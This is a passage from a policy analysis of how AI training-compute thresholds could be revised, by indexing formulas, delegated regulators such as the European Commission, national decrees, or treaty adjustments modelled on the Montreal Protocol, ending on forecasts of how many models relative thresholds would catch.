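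Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in autumn 2024, defends the rising threshold as a first filter. The article focuses on dangerous capabilities that no model has yet, such as real help in building a biological weapon. These will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so if tests of those models find no such capabilities, the threshold can go up. Without a filter, every new model would need the same expensive tests, which large companies could afford much more easily than startups.

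Ball is right that developers try to save compute, but so far they have mostly used the savings to train larger models. His point about smaller firms is harder to answer. A rising threshold can alert a regulator when a dangerous capability first appears, but it doesn't cover later models that reach the same capability with less compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explicitly sets that problem aside. Erben and colleagues would handle it with other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort, which seems reasonable as long as those rules exist.

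The first-filter defence also supports automatic indexing less than it might seem to. It justifies raising the threshold only after tests have found the models above it harmless. A formula raises it every year, even the year after a test finds something alarming. Legislators could make each rise depend on the test results, but somebody would then have to judge those results, and the index would no longer be automatic.

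## The case for letting a regulator or government revise the line

Unlike a formula, a regulator can take test results into account. Suppose a statute raises its compute threshold 4.5-fold every January. In November, government testers find that a model just above the threshold can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The threshold still rises in January, and the law no longer covers new models of that size. A regulator with power over the threshold could have left it unchanged. If tests of every model near the threshold had found nothing worrying, the regulator could have raised it further than the formula did.

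Supporters of a delegated threshold expect cases like this to be common. The evidence about where to set a line includes test results, incident reports, new training methods, the state of society's defences and how many models a regulator has the staff to examine. A formula includes only the quantities its drafters thought of and knew how to measure. Some of the best evidence is also confidential. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of the largest models must report serious incidents, and officials can weigh those reports without publishing them. An index has to use public figures so that companies can work out the line for themselves.

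Legislators could weigh the same evidence, but few have the time. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that agencies can build up expertise in a narrow field, while congressional offices have too many other responsibilities to do so. It suggests that Congress could enact a general definition and let an agency write and update a more detailed one. The agency would then work out where the line must be to serve the purpose Congress had chosen.

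Delegating revisions to a regulator or government depends on the legislature having first decided what the line is for. If a statute leaves open whether the line should cover only the leading models or every model above a fixed level of danger, the official who revises the number has to make that political choice, and technical expertise doesn't help much with it.

### How the European Commission can change the number

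The EU AI Act has the most developed procedure for letting a regulator revise a training-compute threshold. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the thresholds in the article's first two paragraphs, where the only number is 10^25 FLOP, and add benchmarks and indicators. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes that number as an "initial threshold" that is expected to change over time.

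Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary", but this duty is hard to enforce because the Act sets no date for deciding whether an update is necessary. In 2015, after Sweden sued, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a legislative deadline to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government that sued over the compute threshold would instead have to prove that a change had become necessary, and the Commission could answer that it was still studying the matter.

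To change the number, the Commission must follow the steps in *Article 97*, which include consulting experts designated by each member state. The preamble adds that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should engage with scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment, but none of the people consulted can block the change.

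The Commission then adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, at the same time. This starts the three-month period for objections, which either can double. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Either can stop the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. If the Commission proposes 10^26 and a majority in Parliament would prefer 3 × 10^25, Parliament has to choose between 10^26 and the old number.

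Objecting is also fairly hard. Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so a member who stays away in effect helps the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which for an objection means at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission therefore acts first and answers for it afterwards, which van der Mei's *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post Lisbon* calls "ex post" control.

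Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power, by the same majorities, but revocation leaves delegated acts already in force untouched. Suppose the Commission raises the line to 10^26, the scrutiny period passes, and Parliament then decides that the new number is dangerously high. Revoking the power would prevent any further increase, but it would also remove the quickest way to lower the number. Parliament would then need a new law, which normally only the Commission can propose. The current five-year term of the power ends in the summer of 2029. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months earlier, which gives legislators at least one fixed occasion to review it. If Parliament or the Council wants to oppose renewal, it must do so at least three months before the term ends.

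If drafting and consultation took three months, a new threshold would normally take effect six to nine months after work began. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest training runs would by then be two to three times larger. If the Commission wanted the threshold to keep up with the frontier, measured by compute, it would therefore have to choose a number that looked too high when it was drafted.

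### What the Commission may not change

Article 290 allows delegation only for "non-essential elements" of a law. Legislators must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate. The treaty does not list the essential elements. The Court of Justice applies a sensible but imprecise test, treating an element as essential if settling it requires political choices that belong to the legislature.

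The Commission could almost certainly raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The legislators gave it the power to change the number, and their general definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, would not change. The Commission clearly could not use the same power to abolish the duty to report incidents or to exempt European companies.

The definition confines the Commission to a range of thresholds, though the range probably spans more than one order of magnitude. If the Commission set the threshold at 10^30 FLOP, no existing model would come near it, and the presumption would apply to none of them. At 10^22, the law would presume that some quite small models match the best in the world. Either change would formally be an amendment to a threshold, but a court could reasonably annul it for contradicting the definition that the threshold exists to serve.

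It is less clear whether the Commission could use a delegated act to set a formula instead of a number, for example by having the line rise fourfold every year until further notice. The words "amend the thresholds" do not obviously rule this out. But Parliament and the Council could then object only at the start, not when later increases took effect. They might well reject such an act for that reason alone, and if they wanted an index they could put one in the law themselves.

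### The advice for the Joint Research Centre

In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published detailed outside advice on how to use the power. The study, by Erben and colleagues, compared three ways of updating the threshold. It does not represent the Commission's position.

One proposal was to tie the threshold automatically to the largest known training runs. The objections were that this would make planning harder for developers, would encourage leading companies to disclose information strategically and, most seriously, might fail to account for improvements in methods.

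Another option was to review the threshold at set intervals, once or twice a year, after consulting industry and technical experts. That gives officials time to collect evidence about risk, but companies can schedule their training runs around a known review date, and AI can advance considerably in six months.

The last option was to have an expert body assess the threshold continuously. The body could respond to a breakthrough when it happened, but it would need permanent staff, and a developer might come under new duties with little warning. Erben and colleagues also worried that a company might reveal an unreleased model's capabilities to get the threshold moved against its competitors.

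The study tentatively favors continuous assessment. It argues that people who follow the field all year will notice trends that a committee that meets occasionally would miss, and will get better at the work. A permanent office can also keep in touch with regulators abroad, which makes it harder for developers to move to wherever the rules are loosest. The study allows for emergency changes after an unexpected advance, and for a minimum period between ordinary ones.

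The study's summary also recommends that the enforcing authority review the threshold twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and any new evidence about algorithmic progress. The two recommendations are compatible if one office monitors continuously and decides at regular dates. They fit less well with Article 97, which lets Parliament or the Council extend scrutiny of a delegated act to six months. That is the whole interval between reviews, so the AI Office could start one review before it knew whether the threshold from the previous one would take effect. Unless both institutions routinely cleared changes early, the EU could probably manage at most one change a year.

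Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP partly because the AI Office could not assess every model above 10^25. The number of such models was very uncertain, and they projected anywhere from 25 to about 2,000 between August 2025 and August 2026. A regulator with staff for 20 thorough evaluations could just about handle 25 models but not 2,000.

The advice to raise the line also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 already exceeds the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to single out. They recommended that a line reviewed every six months allow in advance for a doubling of training compute, and they admitted that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. This supports delegation, since the experts themselves do not seem to have expected their number to last.

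They also described how the regulator should use evidence of risk to revise the line, which a formula cannot do. If evaluations keep finding little danger in models above the threshold, the regulator should raise it. If some of those models turn out to be dangerous, the regulator should document the danger carefully, including by monitoring the models after release.

### What followed in Brussels

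By the time the study appeared, the Commission was already hearing similar advice from several sources. In July 2025, the independent experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's duties on general-purpose models, published a joint statement. They urged the Commission to raise the compute threshold and set up regular reviews of the code, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to relieve local firms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

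So people who mainly feared dangerous models and governments that mainly feared lost business both asked for a higher line. Their different reasons would matter if models just below the new line proved harmful. An expert who wants the AI Office to concentrate on the most dangerous models would then oppose a further increase, while a government that wants to spare its companies might not.

The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. According to Bertuzzi, it also preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider package of simplifying reforms because it could change the number by itself. This probably helps explain why the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, though it amended much else in the Act.

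An internal note from early 2026 then listed the Commission's priorities for carrying out the Act that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on the note, puts procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models at the top. The priorities also included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission had moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. LexisNexis explains that the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures where the law sets no date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

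In late November 2026, the text of Article 51 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, although that text includes amendments only up to 27 July and would not show a delegated act still awaiting scrutiny. The Act's scientific panel, a group of experts that can alert the Commission to particular models, met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

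The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so until then it had little supervisory evidence of its own to weigh. The Act also gives it other ways to correct for a poor threshold, since it can designate a dangerous model below the line and accept a provider's argument that a model above the line is harmless. But each of those decisions takes staff time, and saving staff time was one of the main reasons for having a numerical threshold.

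Delay is also safer for officials. If they leave the line too low, companies complain about paperwork, but if they raise it, they will be blamed if a newly exempt model then helps someone cause a disaster. The European record so far fits this incentive to delay better than the usual worry that a regulator will give in to industry and relax the line too readily. The Commission had held the power for more than two years, while Parliament and the Council took 250 days to pass the omnibus, so a delegated power is quick only once the body that holds it has decided to act.

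### Governments that set the number themselves

South Korea went further than the EU and left the figure out of its statute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to monitor safety incidents, for AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP and limits these duties to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

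The Korean president issues such a decree after the cabinet has discussed it, without a vote in the National Assembly. The constitution requires a statute to define specifically what it leaves to a decree, much as Article 290 does in the EU, but the Assembly has no three-month period in which it can veto a new number. The government can therefore respond quickly. It may also need to respond less often because of the extra conditions. An old model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP will eventually stop counting as advanced, and the law can then stop covering it without any change to the decree. However, a developer can no longer tell from arithmetic alone whether the duties apply.

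The United States tried a version that rested on the president's authority alone. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce could have replaced compute with another measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts the order with California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have let an agency change only the numbers in an otherwise rigid definition.

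The department never revised the line. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, and it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the line, the reporting duty and the instruction to keep the line current. A Korean president could raise the figure in the decree, but could not repeal the duties in the statute without the Assembly. So if legislators want a line that adapts but still outlasts a change of government, they have to put at least the duty and its purpose in statute.

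### The American limits on delegation

Congress could give an agency power over a compute threshold, within limits set by the Constitution and by how courts read statutes. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate rulemaking only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test has been easy to satisfy. The Court has struck down federal statutes for failing it in only two cases, both from 1935, and in June 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three.

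The major questions doctrine is a more practical obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic and political significance. An agency that used a general power over trade or product safety to license AI models would probably lose in court, especially now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still delegate the number under these doctrines, but it has to do so clearly. A law that stated its purpose, set 10^26 as a starting figure and expressly allowed the Secretary of Commerce to replace that figure would be much safer.

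### Supercomputer exports, 1991 to 2006

American export controls on computers provide the longest record of officials revising a threshold in computing. The government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991, and at least 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From January 1996, exporters needed no licence to sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, or machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

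Congress became uneasy and tightened the procedure in a defence act of November 1997. Before raising the level for these countries, the president had to report to Congress on whether foreign suppliers already sold comparable machines, what military uses the faster machines would have, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress then had 180 days to consider the report, a period it later cut to 60 days.

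The increases continued under the new procedure. The Clinton administration announced four between July 1999 and January 2001, the last to 85,000 MTOPS. In January 2002 the Bush administration announced a rise to 190,000, which was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. In 2006 the Department of Commerce replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, twice examined the reasoning behind the increases. In 1998 it found that the 1996 increase had relied heavily on a Stanford University study that offered little evidence for its claim that computers of this speed had become impossible to control. It also found that officials had not properly analysed how the countries concerned might use the machines for military purposes. In August 2002 it found similar problems with the latest increase. The president's report had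 concentrated on how widely available the machines were and had not fully dealt with their military uses, although the 1997 act required it to.

The auditors complained that the government had not justified the higher limits, though they did not claim the limits were wrong. This is awkward for the argument from judgement, which is that an official can weigh military uses, defences and other things that are hard to measure. In this case officials seem to have relied mainly on market evidence, which a formula could also have used. A formula that doubled the 1996 civilian limit every year would have reached 448,000 MTOPS by 2002, which is more than twice the actual figure but not wildly different from it.

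The 2002 audit came out seven months after the president announced the increase, and the increase stood. An audit before the change took effect would have given Congress findings to act on while it could still object.

A law on AI could require this. Article 97 provides three months between the adoption of a new number and its entry into force, but neither it nor Article 51 lists the questions that the Commission must answer in that time. Legislators could require the regulator to publish what tests have shown about the models it proposes to exempt, and have an independent auditor check the answer before the three months end. They could also require the regulator to publish a decision, with reasons, on a fixed date each year, even when it keeps the old number. The American record shows why a law should require reasons for a change, and the Commission's long silence since 2024 suggests that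 it should require them for keeping the old number too.

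## The case for treaty adjustments that need no new ratification

A national government can change a regulatory threshold for everyone in the country at once. The parties to a treaty have no common authority that could do the same, and an ordinary amendment binds only the states that accept it.

Article 9 of the main ozone treaty, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), sets out a typical amendment procedure. A state proposing an amendment to a protocol (a more detailed treaty under the main one) must have the text circulated six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the amendment. Unless the protocol provides otherwise, the amendment takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and only among the states that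 have ratified it.

As a result, members of the same treaty are bound by different versions of it. By November 2011, 196 parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified its 1990 amendment, but only 171 had ratified the one from 1999. These counts come from *Decision IX/1* (2011), published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. The gap matters more for AI because if a treaty lowered its limit on training compute by amendment, a state that had not ratified the amendment could keep training at the old limit, which would give its rivals a reason not to ratify either.

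### How ozone parties change a limit

The Montreal Protocol's drafters required ratification for new subjects but created a faster procedure, called adjustment, for changing quantities that the treaty already controlled. The Protocol caps each country's yearly production and consumption of each listed chemical, usually at a percentage of the amount in a base year. Under Article 2(9) (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 2*), the parties may adjust those caps and the factors that convert a tonne of each chemical into a common measure of ozone damage or warming.

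The procedure begins with assessments by the Protocol's expert panels. The Secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. They may vote only as a last resort, and a proposal then needs two-thirds of all the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The UN, which keeps the official record of the treaty, notifies every party of the decision. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and none can opt out. It takes effect six months after the notice unless it sets another date.

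The double majority can stop a proposal with wide support. If 110 of 120 developing countries and 15 of 40 other countries vote for a proposal, it has 78 percent of the votes but fails, because it needed at least 21 of the 40. In the Ozone Secretariat's copy of the original 1987 text, the two-thirds in favour instead had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which allowed a few heavy users to block a change. An amendment in 1990 gave developing countries as a group the same power to block as richer ones.

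Adjustments have mostly tightened the caps, but the procedure does not require this. In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to add an exemption for essential uses to one phase-out schedule, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* shows.

### London, Montreal and Kigali

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted it at seven meetings and amended it at five, according to the heading of the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). They did both at the London meeting of June 1990, so the two procedures can be compared directly.

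The 1987 text required developed countries to cut their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to 80 percent of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. The London adjustments, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), replaced these steps with 50 percent from 1995, 15 percent from 1997 and zero from 2000. Developing countries had about ten years longer. The parties also promised to review the schedule in 1992, and that year they brought the end date forward to 1996. The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991).

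Under Article 2(10), the parties must use the ordinary amendment procedure to add a chemical, so the London meeting needed an amendment to add carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some further CFCs. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and at first only for the states that had ratified it.

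The largest later adjustment concerned HCFCs, which industry had adopted as less damaging replacements for CFCs. In September 2007 the 191 parties agreed by consensus to end their use sooner. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, developed countries had to cut their use by 75 percent by 2010 and end it by 2020, while developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2013 and end it by 2030, ten years earlier than before. Both groups kept a small allowance for servicing existing equipment. The change entered into force on 14 May 2008, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sdělení Ministerstva zahraničních věcí o přijetí úprav článků 2F a 5*.

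The same decision promised developing countries stable and sufficient funding to meet the agreed extra costs. The parties could have put the cut to a vote, but they used funding to win agreement instead. That is probably part of why so few governments have resented being bound without a new ratification.

The 2007 adjustment also depended on earlier ratifications. HCFCs had entered the Protocol by amendment in 1992, so a state that had never accepted controls on them had no cap for the parties to adjust. An adjustment can tighten an obligation only for the states that have already accepted it.

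HFCs, another family of replacement chemicals, do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. They were not on the Protocol's lists, so the parties needed an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* (2016), the amendment could enter into force on 1 January 2019 at the earliest, provided that twenty parties had ratified it by then. A decade after Kigali, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had joined, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Qatar were among the 22 that had not.

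Even so, the slow route has worked fairly well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties had met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. A delay of a few years was tolerable because HFCs do their damage gradually, and the twenty-odd absent states could not undo the others' progress. With a limit meant to prevent a single dangerous training run, the harm would not be gradual, and an absent state could undo what the others had achieved.

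### Nerve agents and ships

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows member states to change its list of chemicals without a vote. The list, in the treaty's Annex on Chemicals, has three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A government that wants to change the list sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty. After an evaluation, the organisation's Executive Council recommends for or against the change. If the Council is in favour, the change passes unless a state objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all member states, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change binds all member states, normally 180 days after notice of approval. Formal amendments are far harder to pass because one negative vote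 defeats them.

States first used this procedure to extend the schedules after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent that the schedules did not include. That autumn the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents. Russia, which denied British accusations that it was behind the attack, then made its own proposal. Neither proposal passed by silence, so both went to the full conference, which adopted them by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

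Even hostile governments can therefore update a shared list, but less was at stake here than it appears, because the Convention already banned every toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on the schedules. The new entries only extended declarations and inspections to these agents.

Shipping treaties can bind a state to a change unless the state objects. Under the 1960 version of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment expressly, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 to 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 version, parties can accept a technical change by not objecting, which lawyers call tacit acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts the change by a two-thirds majority. After a set period, usually two years and never less than one, the change counts as accepted unless more than a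 third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. It takes effect six months later for every state that has not objected. Governments used this method after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to agree on new security rules for ships and ports.

| Procedure | A state that says nothing | A state that objects | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
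| Ozone adjustment | is bound | is bound if the others have the votes | 8 months (London, 1990) |
| Ozone amendment | is not bound | is not bound | 25 months (London, 1990) |
| Chemical weapons schedules | is bound | can force a decision by all members, which binds it | 6 months (nerve agents, 2019) |
| Ship safety rules | is bound | is exempt | 19 months (security rules, 2002) |

An opt-out does little harm in shipping because a ship registered in an objecting state still has to enter ports in other countries, which can turn it away if it does not meet the new rules. An AI developer in an objecting state could train a model at the old limit and offer it worldwide over the internet without leaving that state. Tacit acceptance might suit an AI treaty's reporting forms or technical standards, but a limit on training needs a procedure without an opt-out.

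### Adjustable limits in AI treaty drafts

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The leading developers already train with well over a hundred times the higher limit, so the ban would stop new frontier models, measured by compute, from the day it took effect. People could keep using existing models. A technical body created by the agreement could change the limits without requiring the parties to ratify a new text.

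Barnett uses this draft as the basis for a plan to restrain AI development. The plan aims to stop anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build a successor that would. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since each such discovery could force another cut in the limit.

Barnett favors acting before training because a trained model is very hard to get rid of. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. It is also easy to copy, and a state that deleted every copy could probably not prove this to its rivals. Setting the limit too high for a few months could therefore do permanent damage, while setting it too low for that long would mostly cause delay.

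*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a looser arrangement, in which an expert panel meets regularly to revise the limits. It cites the European Commission's delegated acts as a model for quick revision. The panel would use broad capability tests to help choose each new limit, but not to decide directly which training runs to stop, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also recommends a substantial safety margin until the tests improve, and leaves the details to further research.

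The voting rule is one of the harder details. A direct copy of the 1987 ozone rule would require the states in favour to hold at least half of the world's AI computing power. The United States alone probably holds more than that, so it could block any change. A version of the later ozone rule might require separate majorities among the states with large AI data centres and among the rest. Neither group could then outvote the other, but the group with large data centres would be small, and the treaty would achieve little if either the United States or China lost a vote and left.

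### Where the ozone comparison breaks down

The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew fairly well what each cut would achieve, because chemists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of a given CFC destroyed. Halving the tonnage meant about half the damage. Training compute has no such relationship to harm. Lowering a limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP might prevent a model that could start an epidemic, or it might only stop many harmless ones. Two governments with the same test results could disagree in good faith about which is more likely, and more research may not settle the question soon.

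Manufacturers also expected to have substitutes when the parties decided to end the use of CFCs, so a country could give up the chemicals and keep its refrigerators. A government that gives up large training runs can keep the AI systems it already has, but it has no substitute for the more capable ones it gives up. It also has to believe that its rivals are giving them up. Funding made the 2007 decision on HCFCs easier, but it would be harder to compensate a major power for a military or economic lead it thinks it is losing.

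Checking compliance is a further difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Chips that reliably count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and then another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, a treaty body could vote to lower the limit but could not reliably check whether states had complied. Checking also gets harder as the limit falls, because inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips in more places.

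The ozone timetable would also be too slow for AI. Adjustments require six months' notice, and the London adjustments took another eight months to come into force, for a total of 14 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly fourfold if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and about fifteenfold if it is tenfold, which is Ho's best guess. The ozone parties needed long delays because factories had to convert to other chemicals. An AI treaty could shorten the delays, especially for training runs that have not yet started, or let a technical body immediately impose a lower limit for a few months while the parties decide whether to keep it.

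These differences weaken the assumption that changing a number is merely technical, though they do not defeat the case for adjustment. States found it easy to give up ratification in the ozone treaty because they made that assumption.

### What an AI treaty could leave adjustable

A treaty could let its parties adjust the limit within a range that every state has ratified. It might start with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and allow the parties to lower the limit as far as 10^22 by a double-majority vote. They could also reverse a cut by the same vote, because no state would then face more risk than it accepted when it joined. Raising the limit above 10^24 would require an amendment. This makes it easier to tighten the original ban than to relax it, which fits Barnett's point that a dangerous model is hard to undo.

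A run of 10^22 FLOP, the lower end of the range, would cost about $7,000 at the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. A ban at that level would reach university departments and hobbyists, and enforcing it would mean inspecting far more buildings. Governments that ratified a treaty aimed at a few large companies should have to approve such a change at home.

A limit that kept pace with threefold progress a year would reach the bottom of a hundredfold range in about four years, or in two if progress were tenfold. Restrictions on research might lengthen that time, if states could enforce them. An amendment on the ozone model would take at least two years, so negotiators would have to begin it soon after the treaty took effect.

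For a treaty that only required states to report large training runs, the range could be wider and the parties could freely raise or lower the threshold. A mistake would lead to some unnecessary paperwork or some missed information, and the parties could correct it at their next meeting.

The treaty should also require an amendment to turn a reporting duty into a ban, to extend a ban from training to research, or to give inspectors new rights of entry. Each of these changes, like adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol, creates an obligation that some states never accepted.

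Changing what the treaty measures is more awkward. If developers found a way to build dangerous systems with little training but a lot of computation at the time of use, a limit on training compute would become largely irrelevant, and lowering it would not help. Replacing it with a different measure would be a new obligation on any reasonable view, but the slow process of ratification would then apply just when the treaty most needed to change.

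Negotiators could reduce this problem by including several measures from the start, such as total training compute, later-stage training compute and the compute a single system uses when it runs. Some of the initial limits could be set too high to affect anyone. Because all the parties would have ratified each measure and its permitted range, they could later tighten any limit by adjustment if it became important. Agreeing on limits that may never matter would make the initial negotiations longer, but it would be easier than asking states to ratify a new kind of limit after one of them had found a way around the old one.

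## The case for defining the line relative to the most advanced models

A frontier-relative threshold moves whenever somebody trains a better model, so it needs neither a vote nor a growth formula. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If a company then completed a run five times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise fivefold the same day without any official acting. If training runs stopped growing, the threshold would stay where it was.

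A frontier-relative line suits a legislator who wants to single out the few most advanced models, but it is much less suitable for one who worries about a particular dangerous ability.

### Whether a model drops out of the EU's definition

Article 3(64) of the AI Act gives a general definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This is a frontier-relative threshold measured by capability. If a model leads the field in January but a dozen rivals have clearly overtaken it by December, it no longer matches the most advanced models, so its provider might argue that the duties on systemic risk no longer apply.

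The wording mostly supports the provider. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and the preamble to the EU AI Act uses the same present tense. The definition doesn't mention the date a model goes on sale, but one could still read it as fixing the model's status on that date, by comparison with the capabilities recorded up to then. That reading would be easier to administer, and no provider could escape its duties through other companies' progress. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the standard is deliberately broad because it will have to evolve, and the Commission has wide discretion in applying it. So the Commission will probably have to settle the point.

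*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, assumes that models do drop out. It suggests combining several benchmark results into one score, using a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighting that best captures how models differ overall. Its worked example takes the results of four tests as fractions of the maximum, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for science (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval).

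The regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the group it wants to cover, and that model's score becomes the line. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A hypothetical model with results of 70, 50, 50 and 90 percent would score about 1.14, just above the line, and so would be covered. If the regulator later switched to a reference model with results of 80, 65, 80 and 95 percent, the line would rise to about 2.68. The hypothetical model would then be well below the line and no longer covered, though it had not changed.

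Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the line every six months, and they accept that some models would then lose their high-impact status. To save money, they would test models in stages, so that a model scoring below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They also advise replacing any benchmark on which the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum, because its scores no longer separate the most advanced models from the merely good ones. In 2025 they thought HumanEval had plausibly reached that point.

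In practice, the law may still cover a model after newer ones overtake it, because the Act's presumption applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of age. Many models that the general definition might no longer include therefore remain covered until the Commission raises the threshold or accepts a provider's argument that a particular model should be exempt.

### How many models a relative line would catch

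The most detailed forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It estimates how many released models would pass various fixed thresholds by the end of 2028, and how many would fall near the largest training run at the time.

Kumar and Manning started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which gives training compute for about 450 systems. Models must meet at least one of several criteria to be included, such as having a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. They fitted their forecast to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the database lags by some months.

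They first projected the world's total compute use for AI. They got growth of 6.3-fold a year from past data on training, and 3.4-fold from a separate forecast of chip supply and data-centre use. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, a choice they admit was subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that.

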